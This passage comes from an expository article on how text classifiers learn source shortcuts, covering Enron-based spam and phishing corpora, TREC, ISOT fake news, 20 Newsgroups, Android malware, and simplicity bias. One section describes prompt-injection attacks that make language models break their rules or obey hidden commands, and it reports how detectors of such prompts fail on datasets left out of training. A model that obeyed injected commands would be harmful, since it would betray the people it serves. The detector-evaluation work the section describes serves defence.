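|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | farmer-d | Dec 1999 to Jan 2002 | Georgios Paliouras | Dec 2003 to Sept 2005 | 3,672 : 1,500 |
| 2 | kaminski-v | Dec 1999 to May 2001 | SpamAssassin, honeypots | May 2001 to Sept 2005 | 4,361 : 1,496 |
| 3 | kitchen-l | Feb 2001 to Feb 2002 | Bruce Guenter | Aug 2004 to July 2005 | 4,012 : 1,500 |
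| 4 | williams-w3 | Apr 2001 to Feb 2002 | Georgios Paliouras | Dec 2003 to Sept 2005 | 1,500 : 4,500 |
| 5 | beck-s | Jan 2000 to May 2001 | SpamAssassin, honeypots | May 2001 to Sept 2005 | 1,500 : 3,675 |
| 6 | lokay-m | June 2000 to Mar 2002 | Bruce Guenter | Aug 2004 to July 2005 | 1,500 : 4,500 |

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter whose developers also publish a corpus. A honeypot is an address that exists only to attract spam. Guenter's archive appears again in sets 3 and 6.

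The dates could give a filter the same kind of misleading shortcut that caught the SpamBayes users. The ham and spam in each set overlap by no more than a month, so a filter could separate them almost entirely by date. The compilers mostly avoided this problem by deleting the headers. They also deleted HTML tags and left out spam in non-Latin scripts, which a filter could have identified by script alone because all the ham was in Latin script. Each message kept its subject and body, including the names of colleagues, the firm's projects, and any dates that people had typed.

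Researchers who study phishing, in which the sender impersonates somebody trustworthy to steal passwords or money, face the same shortage of ham. Halgaš, Agrafiotis and Nurse (*Catching the Phish*, 2019) combined 10,000 Enron messages with 9,962 from Jose Nazario's public phishing archive. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the words of a message in order, and it labelled 96.74% of the test messages correctly. On a second corpus of 6,951 ham messages from SpamAssassin and older messages from the same phishing archive, it reached 98.91%.

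Halgaš and colleagues sorted each class by date and tested on the most recent messages. Unlike a random split, this guards against a filter that works only on older phishing, but the latest Enron messages still contain Enron's vocabulary. They trained and tested within each corpus separately, although their two corpora had different ham and the same source of phishing, which would have suited a cross-corpus test well. They suggest that their task may be unrealistically hard, because a single inbox would have more pronounced patterns than a mixture of many people's mail. That is plausible as far as the variety of the messages goes, but it ignores the different sources of the two classes, which could make the task easier.

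The practice continues in *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose corpus of 29,142 messages includes 14,571 legitimate ones, 11,419 of them from Enron. Most of the malicious messages came from two phishing archives, Nazario's and the newer Phishing Pot.

### Making the spam look local

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of events at which research groups test their systems on shared data. The organisers of its spam track tried to remove the accidental clues before anyone trained a filter. Privacy made it nearly impossible to publish a group's complete mail, so they combined released Enron mail with recent spam from a public archive (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*). They then altered the spam so that it appeared to have gone to the same recipients as the Enron mail, through the same mail servers and in the same period.

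The resulting corpus has 52,790 spam messages and 39,399 ham messages, according to TREC. Spam makes up 57% of it, the same share as in the mail where Cormack later found "enron" to be only weak evidence of ham. The forged addresses probably explain why the evidence was weak.

The organisers worried that filters might detect the forgery. Cormack says the results indicate that none did, though he doesn't explain his reasoning. The results could at least be compared with those from three private corpora, which needed no forgery because each contained everything that one person had received over a period. He reports that the private results gave the same general impression. On the public corpus, the best filter missed 1.78% of the spam at a setting where it blocked 0.1% of the ham. SpamBayes missed 4.10% of the spam and blocked 0.26% of the ham. These figures slightly overstate how well the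 filters would perform in practice, because the test gave each filter the right answer after every message, as if its user never overlooked a mistake.

A year later, one of TREC's public corpora, in Chinese, came closer to Peters' original arrangement. Its ham came from a mailing list and its spam from a spam trap in the same internet domain. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes this corpus as much easier than the others. It reports results as 100% minus the AUC, so lower is better. OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, scored 0.0035% on the Chinese corpus. It scored 0.054% on the English public corpus, where the organisers had again altered most of the spam to match the ham, and 0.036% and 0.130% on two people's private mail.

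Eight of the nine filters had a lower figure on the Chinese corpus than on the English one, and for several of the best the difference was about tenfold. Cormack doesn't explain the difference. The results are consistent with filters picking up the different traces that a list and a spam trap would leave in the mail, but the corpora also differ in language and in the kind of spam, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

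In 2007 the organisers found a public corpus that needed no such alterations. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes it as all the messages delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July of that year, 25,220 of them ham and 50,199 spam. Both classes therefore have the same recipients, server and dates. The ham still has vocabulary that the spam lacks, because the server's users had their own friends and interests, but a filter on that server would encounter the same difference in practice. Neither the altered 2005 corpus nor the 2007 corpus shows how a filter would perform on another organisation's server, because nobody in these tests trained a filter on one corpus and tested it on the other.

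### Names that mark ham in Enron-trained filters

When the spam comes from a separate archive and nobody disguises it, classifiers learn the names of Enron's staff as signs of legitimate mail, just as they learned the name George from Spambase. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained logistic regression models on Enron ham and Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016. In the model covering all the years, the ten strongest ham tokens included "dave" and "daren", along with words common in business letters. He attributes the two names to the nature of the Enron data and says that most datasets would not produce them.

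He had tried to prevent something like this by removing common words such as "the", along with some other words that caused bias, before training. He also used only the text of the messages, without headers. The names still remained. He also gave the models the hour and weekday on which each message arrived, and in some months these were among the strongest signs of ham. He infers that spam was rarer at those times. An office would get most of its mail during working hours, so arrival time may also be specific to the firm, although people elsewhere keep office hours too.

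As on python-list, the ham also influenced what counted as a sign of spam. Most of the top spam tokens in the model for all years were names of character encodings, which computers use to store different alphabets. In the later years, "shift_jis", an encoding for Japanese, was a strong spam token. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda suggests that spammers may have adopted new encodings to evade filters, or that the Enron mail, which dates from 2000 and 2001, may have lacked them. If the second explanation is right, this filter would treat ordinary mail from Japan as suspicious because Enron received almost no mail in Japanese.

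### One employee's filter on another employee's mail

Singh's master's project comes closest to measuring what happens when a filter is tested on a different person's ham. He built six new datasets from the mailboxes of the same six Enron employees, but paired each mailbox with a different spam source than in the original set. Farmer's ham, for example, was paired with Paliouras's spam in the original set and Guenter's in the new one. Singh then trained a model on each original set using XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, and tested every model on all six new sets.

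For each new set, the model trained on the same employee's mail let through the largest share of the ham, from 82.9% for Lokay to 96.3% for Kaminski. Singh reports that models trained on other employees' mail did poorly on ham, and he concludes that a filter of this kind works well only for its owner. All six people worked for the same firm, so every model's training mail mentioned the firm's name and its general business. The differences between the models must therefore come from narrower things, such as colleagues, projects and writing habits. A filter moved to another firm would lose the shared vocabulary as well and would presumably perform even worse, but Singh did not test that.

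However, the comparison has a serious weakness. Farmer's mailbox supplied 3,672 ham messages to the original set and 3,669 to the new one, from exactly the same months, so most of the test ham had probably been in the matching model's training data. This leakage would favour the owner's model, just as familiar names would. The figures for Lokay hint that leakage affected the results. The original set held 1,500 of his ham messages and the new one 2,364, so at least 864 of the test messages were new to his model, and the matching model did worst on this set.

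The proportions of ham and spam also differ between the sets. Singh ran another test in which the filter was trained and tested on the same dataset, retraining after every 100 messages. In the three sets with mostly ham, it let through about 98% of the ham and caught between 88% and 92% of the spam. In the three with mostly spam, it let through only 89% to 94% of the ham but caught about 99% of the spam. The employees also differ between the two groups, so the proportions may not be the whole cause, but the errors changed in the direction one would expect, since a model trained on three spam messages for every ham message starts with higher odds that a message is spam.

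This could have produced a difference of several percentage points between employees even if their vocabulary had no effect, but it does not explain the main result. The models for Williams, Beck and Lokay had trained on mostly spam, which should have made them more likely to classify mail as spam. They still let through more of their owners' ham than the models for Farmer, Kaminski and Kitchen did, which had trained on mostly ham. In this comparison, training on the owner's mailbox had more effect than the proportion of spam, whether the models had learned the mailbox's vocabulary or the messages themselves.

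Singh also found that the model trained on Williams's mail caught over 99.5% of the spam in every new set. He credits the spam that Paliouras collected, which he thinks was more varied than the rest. A simpler explanation is the balance of the training mail, since this model had also trained on three times as much spam as ham. We can't tell which explanation is right from the spam figures alone, because a filter that blocked everything would catch 100%.

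### Other reasons for a lower score

A filter can lose accuracy because spam changes over the years, even if the legitimate mail stays the same. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda used the same Enron ham with every year's spam. His model for 2000 lost accuracy rapidly on spam from after 2001, then levelled off. Unfamiliar ham cannot have caused that loss, because the ham was the same throughout. He suggests that the spam had changed, or that the model had too little to learn from because Guenter's archive holds few messages from 2000.

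The models he trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained quite accurate on all the other years. He attributes this to larger training sets and to features that spam kept throughout the period. But a model that recognised Enron's mail and called everything else spam would also score well in every year, however much the spam changed, because all the legitimate mail in the tests came from Enron. He would have needed legitimate mail from another source to tell these explanations apart.

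A filter's score can also fall in use because the proportions of the two classes have changed, even if its error rates have not. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) work through the arithmetic in *SOK*, a survey of phishing research. If a classifier is right about 90% of attacks and 90% of legitimate messages, then 90% of the messages it flags are attacks when the test has equal numbers of each. If attacks make up only 10% of the mail, that share falls to 50%, because there are nine times as many legitimate messages as attacks. Peters and TREC both reported separate error rates for ham and spam, which this change in proportions does not affect.

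Das and colleagues list balanced datasets and a lack of generalisation studies among the faults of the phishing research they surveyed. They add that phishing email detectors are hard to compare even when researchers use the same phishing archive, because each group tends to use its own legitimate mail or a private company's. A detector learns from both classes, so a high detection rate may depend partly on legitimate mail that other researchers cannot examine.

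Collectors also disagree about what spam is. Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*, define it as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient, and they reject the definition that spam is whatever the user thinks it is. By their rule, an unwanted newsletter from a shop where the recipient has an account is ham, although the recipient may well have filed it as spam. A fraudulent invoice written for one accountant isn't spam either, because it wasn't sent indiscriminately, but it belongs in a phishing corpus. If a filter learns one definition and a tester applies another, some of the filter's errors will be disagreements about the label.

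All these difficulties meet in the 2026 corpus. Shang and colleagues counted SpamAssassin's spam as malicious, along with the phishing. Their detector, PhishSigma++, looks at relations between parts of a message, such as whether the sender's domain resembles the domain in a link, together with certain groups of keywords. On the whole corpus it reached an F1 of 0.9675. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged messages that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious messages that the detector flags. They also report the accuracy for each source:

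| Source | Class | Messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enron | legitimate | 11,419 | 99.7% |
| Nazario | phishing | 4,818 | 99.1% |
| Phishing Pot | phishing | 7,893 | 98.9% |
| SpamAssassin | legitimate | 3,152 | 89.1% |
| SpamAssassin | spam | 1,860 | 73.4% |

The detector is almost perfect on the three sources that each supply only one class and much worse on SpamAssassin, the only source that supplies both. Weighted by number of messages, its accuracy on SpamAssassin is about 83%, while labelling every SpamAssassin message legitimate would give 63%. One would expect this pattern from a detector that partly recognises where a message came from, since the source reveals the label for the other three but not for SpamAssassin.

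Shang and colleagues give two other explanations for the gap. SpamAssassin's messages are older and are largely commercial and bulk mail on other subjects, and its spam differs in kind from the phishing that makes up most of the malicious class. Both explanations are reasonable and compatible with the first one. Shang and colleagues also acknowledge that their testing method may overestimate how well the detector generalises if a message's source correlates with its label.

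They also tested two neural models that others had trained and published, without training them further. On the same corpus, one reached an F1 of 0.937 and the other 0.858. The gap between these scores is larger than the gap between the better model and PhishSigma++, which had been trained on this corpus. The scores are cross-corpus results only if the two models were trained on other collections. If their training data included Enron's mail or Nazario's phishing, both of which are public and widely used, the scores partly reflect memorisation.

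## Does the same happen in other text collections?

Email classifiers learned to treat the names of Enron's staff as signs of legitimacy, and a similar shortcut can arise wherever one publisher supplies a whole class of texts. The most thoroughly measured case outside email is the news corpus ISOT, also known as "Fake and Real News". It contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Researchers often use it to train detectors of false news and routinely report scores above 0.98.

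Scores that high are odd, because deciding whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the story. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the detectors to find out what they had learned. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who released the code so that others can repeat the calculations.

### When the publisher decides the label

No publisher appears in both the real and fake classes of ISOT, so source and label are confounded, as in Ling-Spam. Reuters articles are labelled real and articles from flagged outlets are labelled fake, whether or not the individual story is true.

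Each article also has a subject field. Real articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones under six other subjects. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it classified every held-out article correctly.

The plainest clue in the articles is the agency's name. Reuters reports usually open with a city followed by "(Reuters)". This tag occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones (about nine articles). A rule that labels articles with the tag real and all others fake would therefore be right about 99.6% of the time.

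Verma next trained a logistic regression model on the titles and bodies, leaving out the subject and date fields, and measured its F1 with "fake" as the target class. On the original text the model reached 0.9935, slightly less than the single rule would. Removing the agency's name ought to hurt a model that depends on it, but the effect was small:

| Text given to the model | F1 on held-out articles |
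|---|---:|
| Original titles and bodies | 0.9935 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicate articles removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

The duplicates are a case of leakage, because in a random split of the original corpus, 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the duplicates lowered the model's score slightly more than removing the name did. With both removed, it still scored far higher than one would expect of a program that cannot check facts.

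### A house style as well as a name

The model's weights show that, once the agency's name was gone, it relied on words that have little to do with whether a story is true. The strongest signs of a real article include "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox". Reuters journalists attribute statements to speakers and give the weekday of an event. The strongest signs of a fake article include "video", "featured", "image", "getty" and "watch". The other outlets embed videos and credit their pictures to Getty Images, a photo agency.

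Verma then deleted the strongest words from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained one of them. F1 was 0.9758 without the top 10 words, 0.9600 without the top 100, and still 0.9263 without the top 1,000. The classifier can therefore recognise an agency by its house style as well as its name, because the agency's conventions affect many ordinary words, each of which is weak evidence of where an article came from. Much of the vocabulary in ISOT can make up for deleted words, whereas in Spambase "hp" and a few related tokens may have made up for the loss of "george".

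However, the top twenty words also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "republican", which reflect subject matter more than style. Nearly half of the real articles are filed as world news, while only 778 of the fake ones are filed under "Middle-east", the only fake subject that is clearly foreign. A detector could therefore classify some articles correctly by distinguishing American politics from foreign affairs. Verma describes what remains after the cleaning as editorial style, but deleting the top words removes both kinds of word at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

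Whatever the mixture, a model needs little text to learn it. Verma's model reached an F1 of 0.9334 with 543 training articles, 2% of the full training set, and 0.9265 with only the headlines of all the training articles.

A regional newspaper that embeds videos and credits its photographs to Getty would have several of the features that count against an article here, even if its reporting were careful. Verma did not test the models on such a newspaper, but two other tests varied the articles' subjects and dates.

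### New subjects and later dates

In the first of these tests, the models trained on articles about some subjects and classified articles about others. The training data contained Reuters's political reports and fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test data contained Reuters's world news and fake articles from the three remaining subjects. Verma compared DistilBERT, a small pretrained neural network that takes each word's context into account, with the best of four linear models, which add up one weight per word or word pair.

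The new test set also had a different balance of classes. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of this one, which lowers precision by itself. Verma therefore reported several measures:

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 as deployed | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
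| F1 with the original class balance | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The first row shows the performance a user would have experienced. For the second row, Verma discarded real articles at random until the test set had the original balance. This restored about three quarters of the linear model's lost F1 and somewhat more than half of DistilBERT's. The third row keeps the new balance but uses the best-performing threshold, which a developer could choose only by knowing the correct labels in advance. Much of the fall in the first row therefore comes from the class balance and an unsuitable threshold, but both models also lost some of their ability to distinguish the classes, DistilBERT more than the linear model.

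Average precision measures that ability without using a threshold. It ranks the articles from most to least likely to be fake, computes the precision at each fake article, and averages the results. The change in class balance still affects it somewhat, although Verma treats it as immune. When fake articles are rare, the same tendency to rank real articles too high puts more real articles above each fake one, so average precision falls further. AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the balance, and it fell less, by 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT. Performance fell on every measure, but the linear model's drop in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 probably overstates its loss.

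DistilBERT caught 99.92% of the fake articles, but its precision was only 0.1489, which implies that it labelled about 77% of Reuters's world news as fake. The corresponding figure for the linear model is between 5% and 6%. Reuters wrote the real articles in both halves of the test, so a model that had learned only the agency's general house style would still have recognised them. DistilBERT behaved more as if it had learned to recognise Reuters's political reports and labelled everything else fake.

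Verma interprets the result as the larger model fitting the publisher's traces more closely. If so, those traces must be specific to something narrower than the publisher, perhaps one desk's habits or simply the subject. The test cannot separate these possibilities because, as Verma acknowledges, the subject labels also correspond to different parts of each publication and different collection periods.

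The collapse persisted over five training runs. DistilBERT's deployed F1 on the new subjects averaged 0.2575, and its average precision was below the linear model's in every run. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training subjects was nearly perfect each time, so that test did not reveal the problem. However, Verma tried only one neural network, with standard settings and no tuning.

Splitting the articles by date had hardly any effect. When the models were trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, average precision was 0.9964 for the linear model and 0.9999 for DistilBERT, although only 11.3% of the test articles were fake. The same publishers supplied both periods, and their habits had presumably changed little. A test on the most recent texts, like the one in the phishing study that used Enron's mail, can therefore miss this kind of shortcut.

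### From articles to single statements

In a cross-corpus test, Verma trained the models on the whole cleaned corpus and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of short political claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT, where chance is 0.5. All three were less accurate than simply labelling every statement real, which would be correct 56.35% of the time.

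The models were close to useless on these statements, but ISOT and LIAR differ in more than their sources. LIAR statements average 18 words, while ISOT articles average 415. A single sentence has no dateline or picture credit, and it contains few of the small habits that make a style recognisable over several paragraphs. The labels also mean different things, since PolitiFact judged each claim separately and ISOT's articles were labelled by publisher.

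Verma doesn't report how well a classifier trained on LIAR itself does on the same statements. If it also scored close to chance, the failure would be better evidence of how little one can tell from 18 words than of what a classifier learns from ISOT. Verma does propose repeating the test on full-length articles from an independent collection, which would change the source while keeping the length roughly the same.

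### Style as evidence of origin

Another way to separate truth from source is to have the same writer produce both the true and the false texts. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) did this with language models. Scholars have long used stylometry, the analysis of writing style, to identify who wrote disputed documents.

Schuster and colleagues gave a language model called Grover articles from the broadcaster CNN, each followed by a question about the story, and kept the first sentence it generated in reply. People then marked each answer as true or false. Grover also includes a detector that judges articles by their style, and the researchers trained this detector further on some of the marked examples. It told true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class.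 This modest success was partly due to length, because false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length reached 56%, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words.

In another version of the experiment, people wrote the true answers and Grover wrote the false ones. Each class now had a different kind of writer, as in ISOT, and accuracy rose to 83%. When a machine had added a single sentence to the end of a *New York Times* article, the detector could tell that article from an untouched one 95% of the time. The detector could evidently pick up one added sentence, but it responded mostly to who or what had written the sentence and much less to whether it was true.

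Schuster and colleagues made a second dataset in which the style stayed almost constant. They took *New York Times* articles and added or removed words such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a statement. The detector was right 53% of the time with two such changes per article and 65% of the time with ten.

One volunteer who saw only the articles with Grover's answers reached an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while another who could also consult outside sources reached 0.84. With one person in each condition, the exact figures mean little, but the higher score with outside sources is what one would expect if the evidence of truth lies mostly outside the text.

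These language models date from 2019, and newer ones write quite differently. The experiments also don't rule out that style can sometimes reveal a lie. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed how they wrote or spoke when deceiving someone, and they argue that language models don't change their style in this way. For ISOT, the useful result is that the same detector improved from 71% to 83% when a text's origin revealed its label.

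### Posters and headers in 20 Newsgroups

The problem is much older than fake-news detection. The 20 Newsgroups corpus contains about 18,000 posts on 20 topics, according to *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The posts come from Usenet, the discussion network that also supplied posts to python-list. Developers use the corpus to test whether a classifier can identify a post's topic from its words.

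In the 20 newsgroups collection, each message is labelled with the group where it was posted, so a classifier can predict the label from anything peculiar to a group's members or their software, rather than from the topic. Individual names can easily become such clues because the vocabulary is so large. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* counts 34,118 different tokens in one sample of 2,034 training posts, with about 159 in an average post. It warns that classifiers easily come to rely on newsgroup headers, and that many reach very high F1 scores but can't generalise to other documents. It therefore recommends filtering the text for more realistic training. Headers are obvious candidates for removal, as are signatures and quotations from other posts, which can both repeat a regular contributor's name.

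In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94.0% of the held-out posts. They found that the words influencing individual decisions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

The word's meaning gives no hint that it signals atheism. It most likely comes, together with "Host", from a header line that names the computer a person posted from, so the difference would depend on how each group's members connected to Usenet. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then picks up the names of people who posted often. The surname of a prolific atheist poster signals atheism to this classifier, just as "daren" signalled legitimate mail to the model trained on Enron's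 mail.

For a test outside the corpus, Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. They compared the original classifier with one trained on a cleaned version of the posts, from which somebody had removed many of the words that would not generalise by hand:

| Training posts | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
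| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on scores from the held-out posts would have chosen the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. The right-hand column compares both classifiers on the same web pages. These pages differ from newsgroup posts in length, tone and purpose, which could lower any classifier's score, but this affects both classifiers, so the 11.7-point difference between them must come from the training text.

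The cleaned classifier's accuracy was still almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the posts. Some names may have survived the cleaning, or people may discuss religion differently on a website than in an argument with strangers. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Keeping the unwanted words raised held-out accuracy by 5.4 points in this corpus, which makes it tempting to leave them in.

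### Where an Android app came from

Classifiers can also learn this kind of shortcut from data other than prose, such as Android apps. Researchers who study Android malware detection often take their apps from AndroZoo, an archive of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports that about 80% of the apps in the archive come from Google Play, the official store. Among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, however, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps without regard to their origin will therefore get most of the harmless ones from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from Chinese markets.

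To measure the effect, the experimenters built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to the first and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the second. They trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset, using the feature sets of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Features | Malicious apps from | Accuracy | Recall |
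|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drebin | Chinese markets | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| Drebin | Google Play | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs | Chinese markets | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 94.8% | 73.4% |

When all the apps came from the same store, the Drebin version missed 15.4% of the malicious apps, up from 3.6%. Its accuracy barely changed, because ten of every eleven apps are harmless, and a program that called every app harmless would be right 91% of the time.

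One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address "play.google.com". This token is dataset-specific because it names the source, and the experimenters conclude that the classifier had learned to tell the apps' origins apart. The fall in recall fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Malicious apps in an official store may also be harder to detect because their makers disguise them more carefully. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the address was among the top features.

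The same researchers reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that 90% had at least some sampling bias, meaning that the collected data did not represent the data the system would process in practice. They chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the figure is only a rough guide to the field. Sampling bias also does not always produce a shortcut.

### Leaving out a whole dataset of prompts

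Developers have recently begun training text classifiers to detect malicious prompts. A prompt is the text that instructs a large language model, and attackers write prompts to make a model break its rules or obey commands hidden in a document. The training data combines many public datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. Enron's email is again one of these datasets, used as harmless text.

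A classifier can exploit this arrangement by recognising the dataset, so some researchers now test on datasets not used in training. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three public datasets for training and others for testing. One of its tests combines attacks from one dataset with harmless prompts written to resemble attacks from another dataset.

 

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, describes a more systematic test. For each dataset in his collection, Fomin trains a classifier on all the others and tests it on that one. The collection has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He merges two closely related datasets, which leaves six entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed.

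The classifiers are mostly logistic regression models. Their inputs are activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left the test dataset out of training. With three other language models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

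Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy for each:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

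The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences may not mean much, but most of the differences are large. The Enron row is most similar to the spam-filter experiments. A classifier trained on some of Enron's mail raised false alarms on 0.8% of the rest, while one trained without any Enron mail raised them on 17.4%, though the messages were ordinary business email. Another dataset in the collection, BIPIA, also includes emails and is 95% malicious. A classifier trained without Enron may therefore have learned that text laid out as an email is suspicious.

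The largest fall was on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset would not be enough to predict the label. A classifier can still learn a distinction between the two classes that holds only within one dataset, such as the habits of the people who wrote its attacks. A new dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the others lack, and the classifier would then fail because it had no examples of them, not because it had learned a shortcut.

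Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A separate classifier using the same activations identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts, so the datasets are easy to tell apart. But when he removed 14 dataset-dependent features from a version of the detector with more interpretable features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. He suggests that other features compensated, much as they did when Verma deleted a thousand words from ISOT.

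He also ran two published detectors trained on other collections of prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of the harmless prompts but caught just 8% of the attacks hidden in documents and similar material. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones. Some of the errors may come from disagreement about what counts as malicious, just as collectors of spam disagree about what counts as spam. Both developers built their detectors to find injected instructions, while Fomin's malicious class also includes direct requests for harmful information.

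## Why does training settle on the shortcut, and do larger models avoid it?

Suppose all the ham in a corpus comes from one firm and all the spam from elsewhere. A classifier could accept any message from the firm, or it could accept any message that isn't unsolicited advertising. Both rules label every training message correctly, so the data do not determine which one produced the labels. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. To tell the rules apart, the developer would need messages on which they disagree, such as ordinary letters from strangers or advertising from the firm's own staff.

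*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could reach zero training error by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. Which one it learns has to depend on something other than the error, such as the learning algorithm, the form of the model or any earlier training.

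### Two imperfect cues

Real corpora often contain a few exceptions, and then the data favour one rule. In an invented corpus, half the messages are ham and half are spam. A content cue, such as whether the message asks for money, agrees with the label 90% of the time, while a source cue, whether the message contains the firm's name, agrees 99% of the time. The two cues are independent within each class.

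The content cue is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its best log-odds weight is ln 9, or 2.20. The source cue is right 99 times for every time it is wrong, so its best weight is ln 99, or 4.60. When the cues conflict, the difference of 2.40 favours the source cue by odds of 11 to 1. The classifier therefore follows the source cue in every conflict and makes the same decisions as one that uses only the source cue.

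At another firm, no message contains the first firm's name, so the source cue always points to spam and the filter blocks everything. It is right about half the mail, whereas the content cue alone would still be right about 90%. Adding two more content cues, each 90% accurate and independent of the rest, helps but doesn't solve the problem:

| Cues in the classifier | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy where the source cue is uninformative |
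|---|---:|---:|
| One content cue | 90% | 90% |
| One content cue and the source cue | 99% | 50% |
| Three content cues | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Three content cues and the source cue | 99.6% | 86.4% |

The three content cues can outvote the source cue only when they all agree.

A classifier can learn the shortcut without any defect in the learning algorithm, because weights that rely on it are the best possible for mail like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar point for regression. It shows a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on test data from the same distribution, so relying on the feature can reduce that error. Four theories from 2020 explain why training can favour a shortcut even when the content cue is at least as accurate, or why a larger model may not help.

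### A preference for simple rules

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave neural networks several cues that each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. A simple cue needed one piece, because positive values meant one class and negative values the other. In a complex cue, the classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line, so the boundary needed several pieces.

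They then tested which cues the trained networks used. Shuffling the simple cue among the test examples, so that it no longer matched the labels, reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex cues changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple cue. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the experimenters removed the simple one.

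The same thing happened with pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In another experiment, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. Networks of six different sizes still relied on the simple cue and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Unlike in the two-cue example, the preferred cue was less accurate even on data from the training distribution.

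An organisation's name is about as simple as a text feature can be, since a classifier can use it with one weight on one token. Deciding whether a message is unsolicited usually requires a combination of words. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are generally simple, but their experiments did not include text. Text shortcuts can also be more complicated than a name. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) divides them into styles, concepts and occurrences of particular words, and a firm's mail could contain all three.

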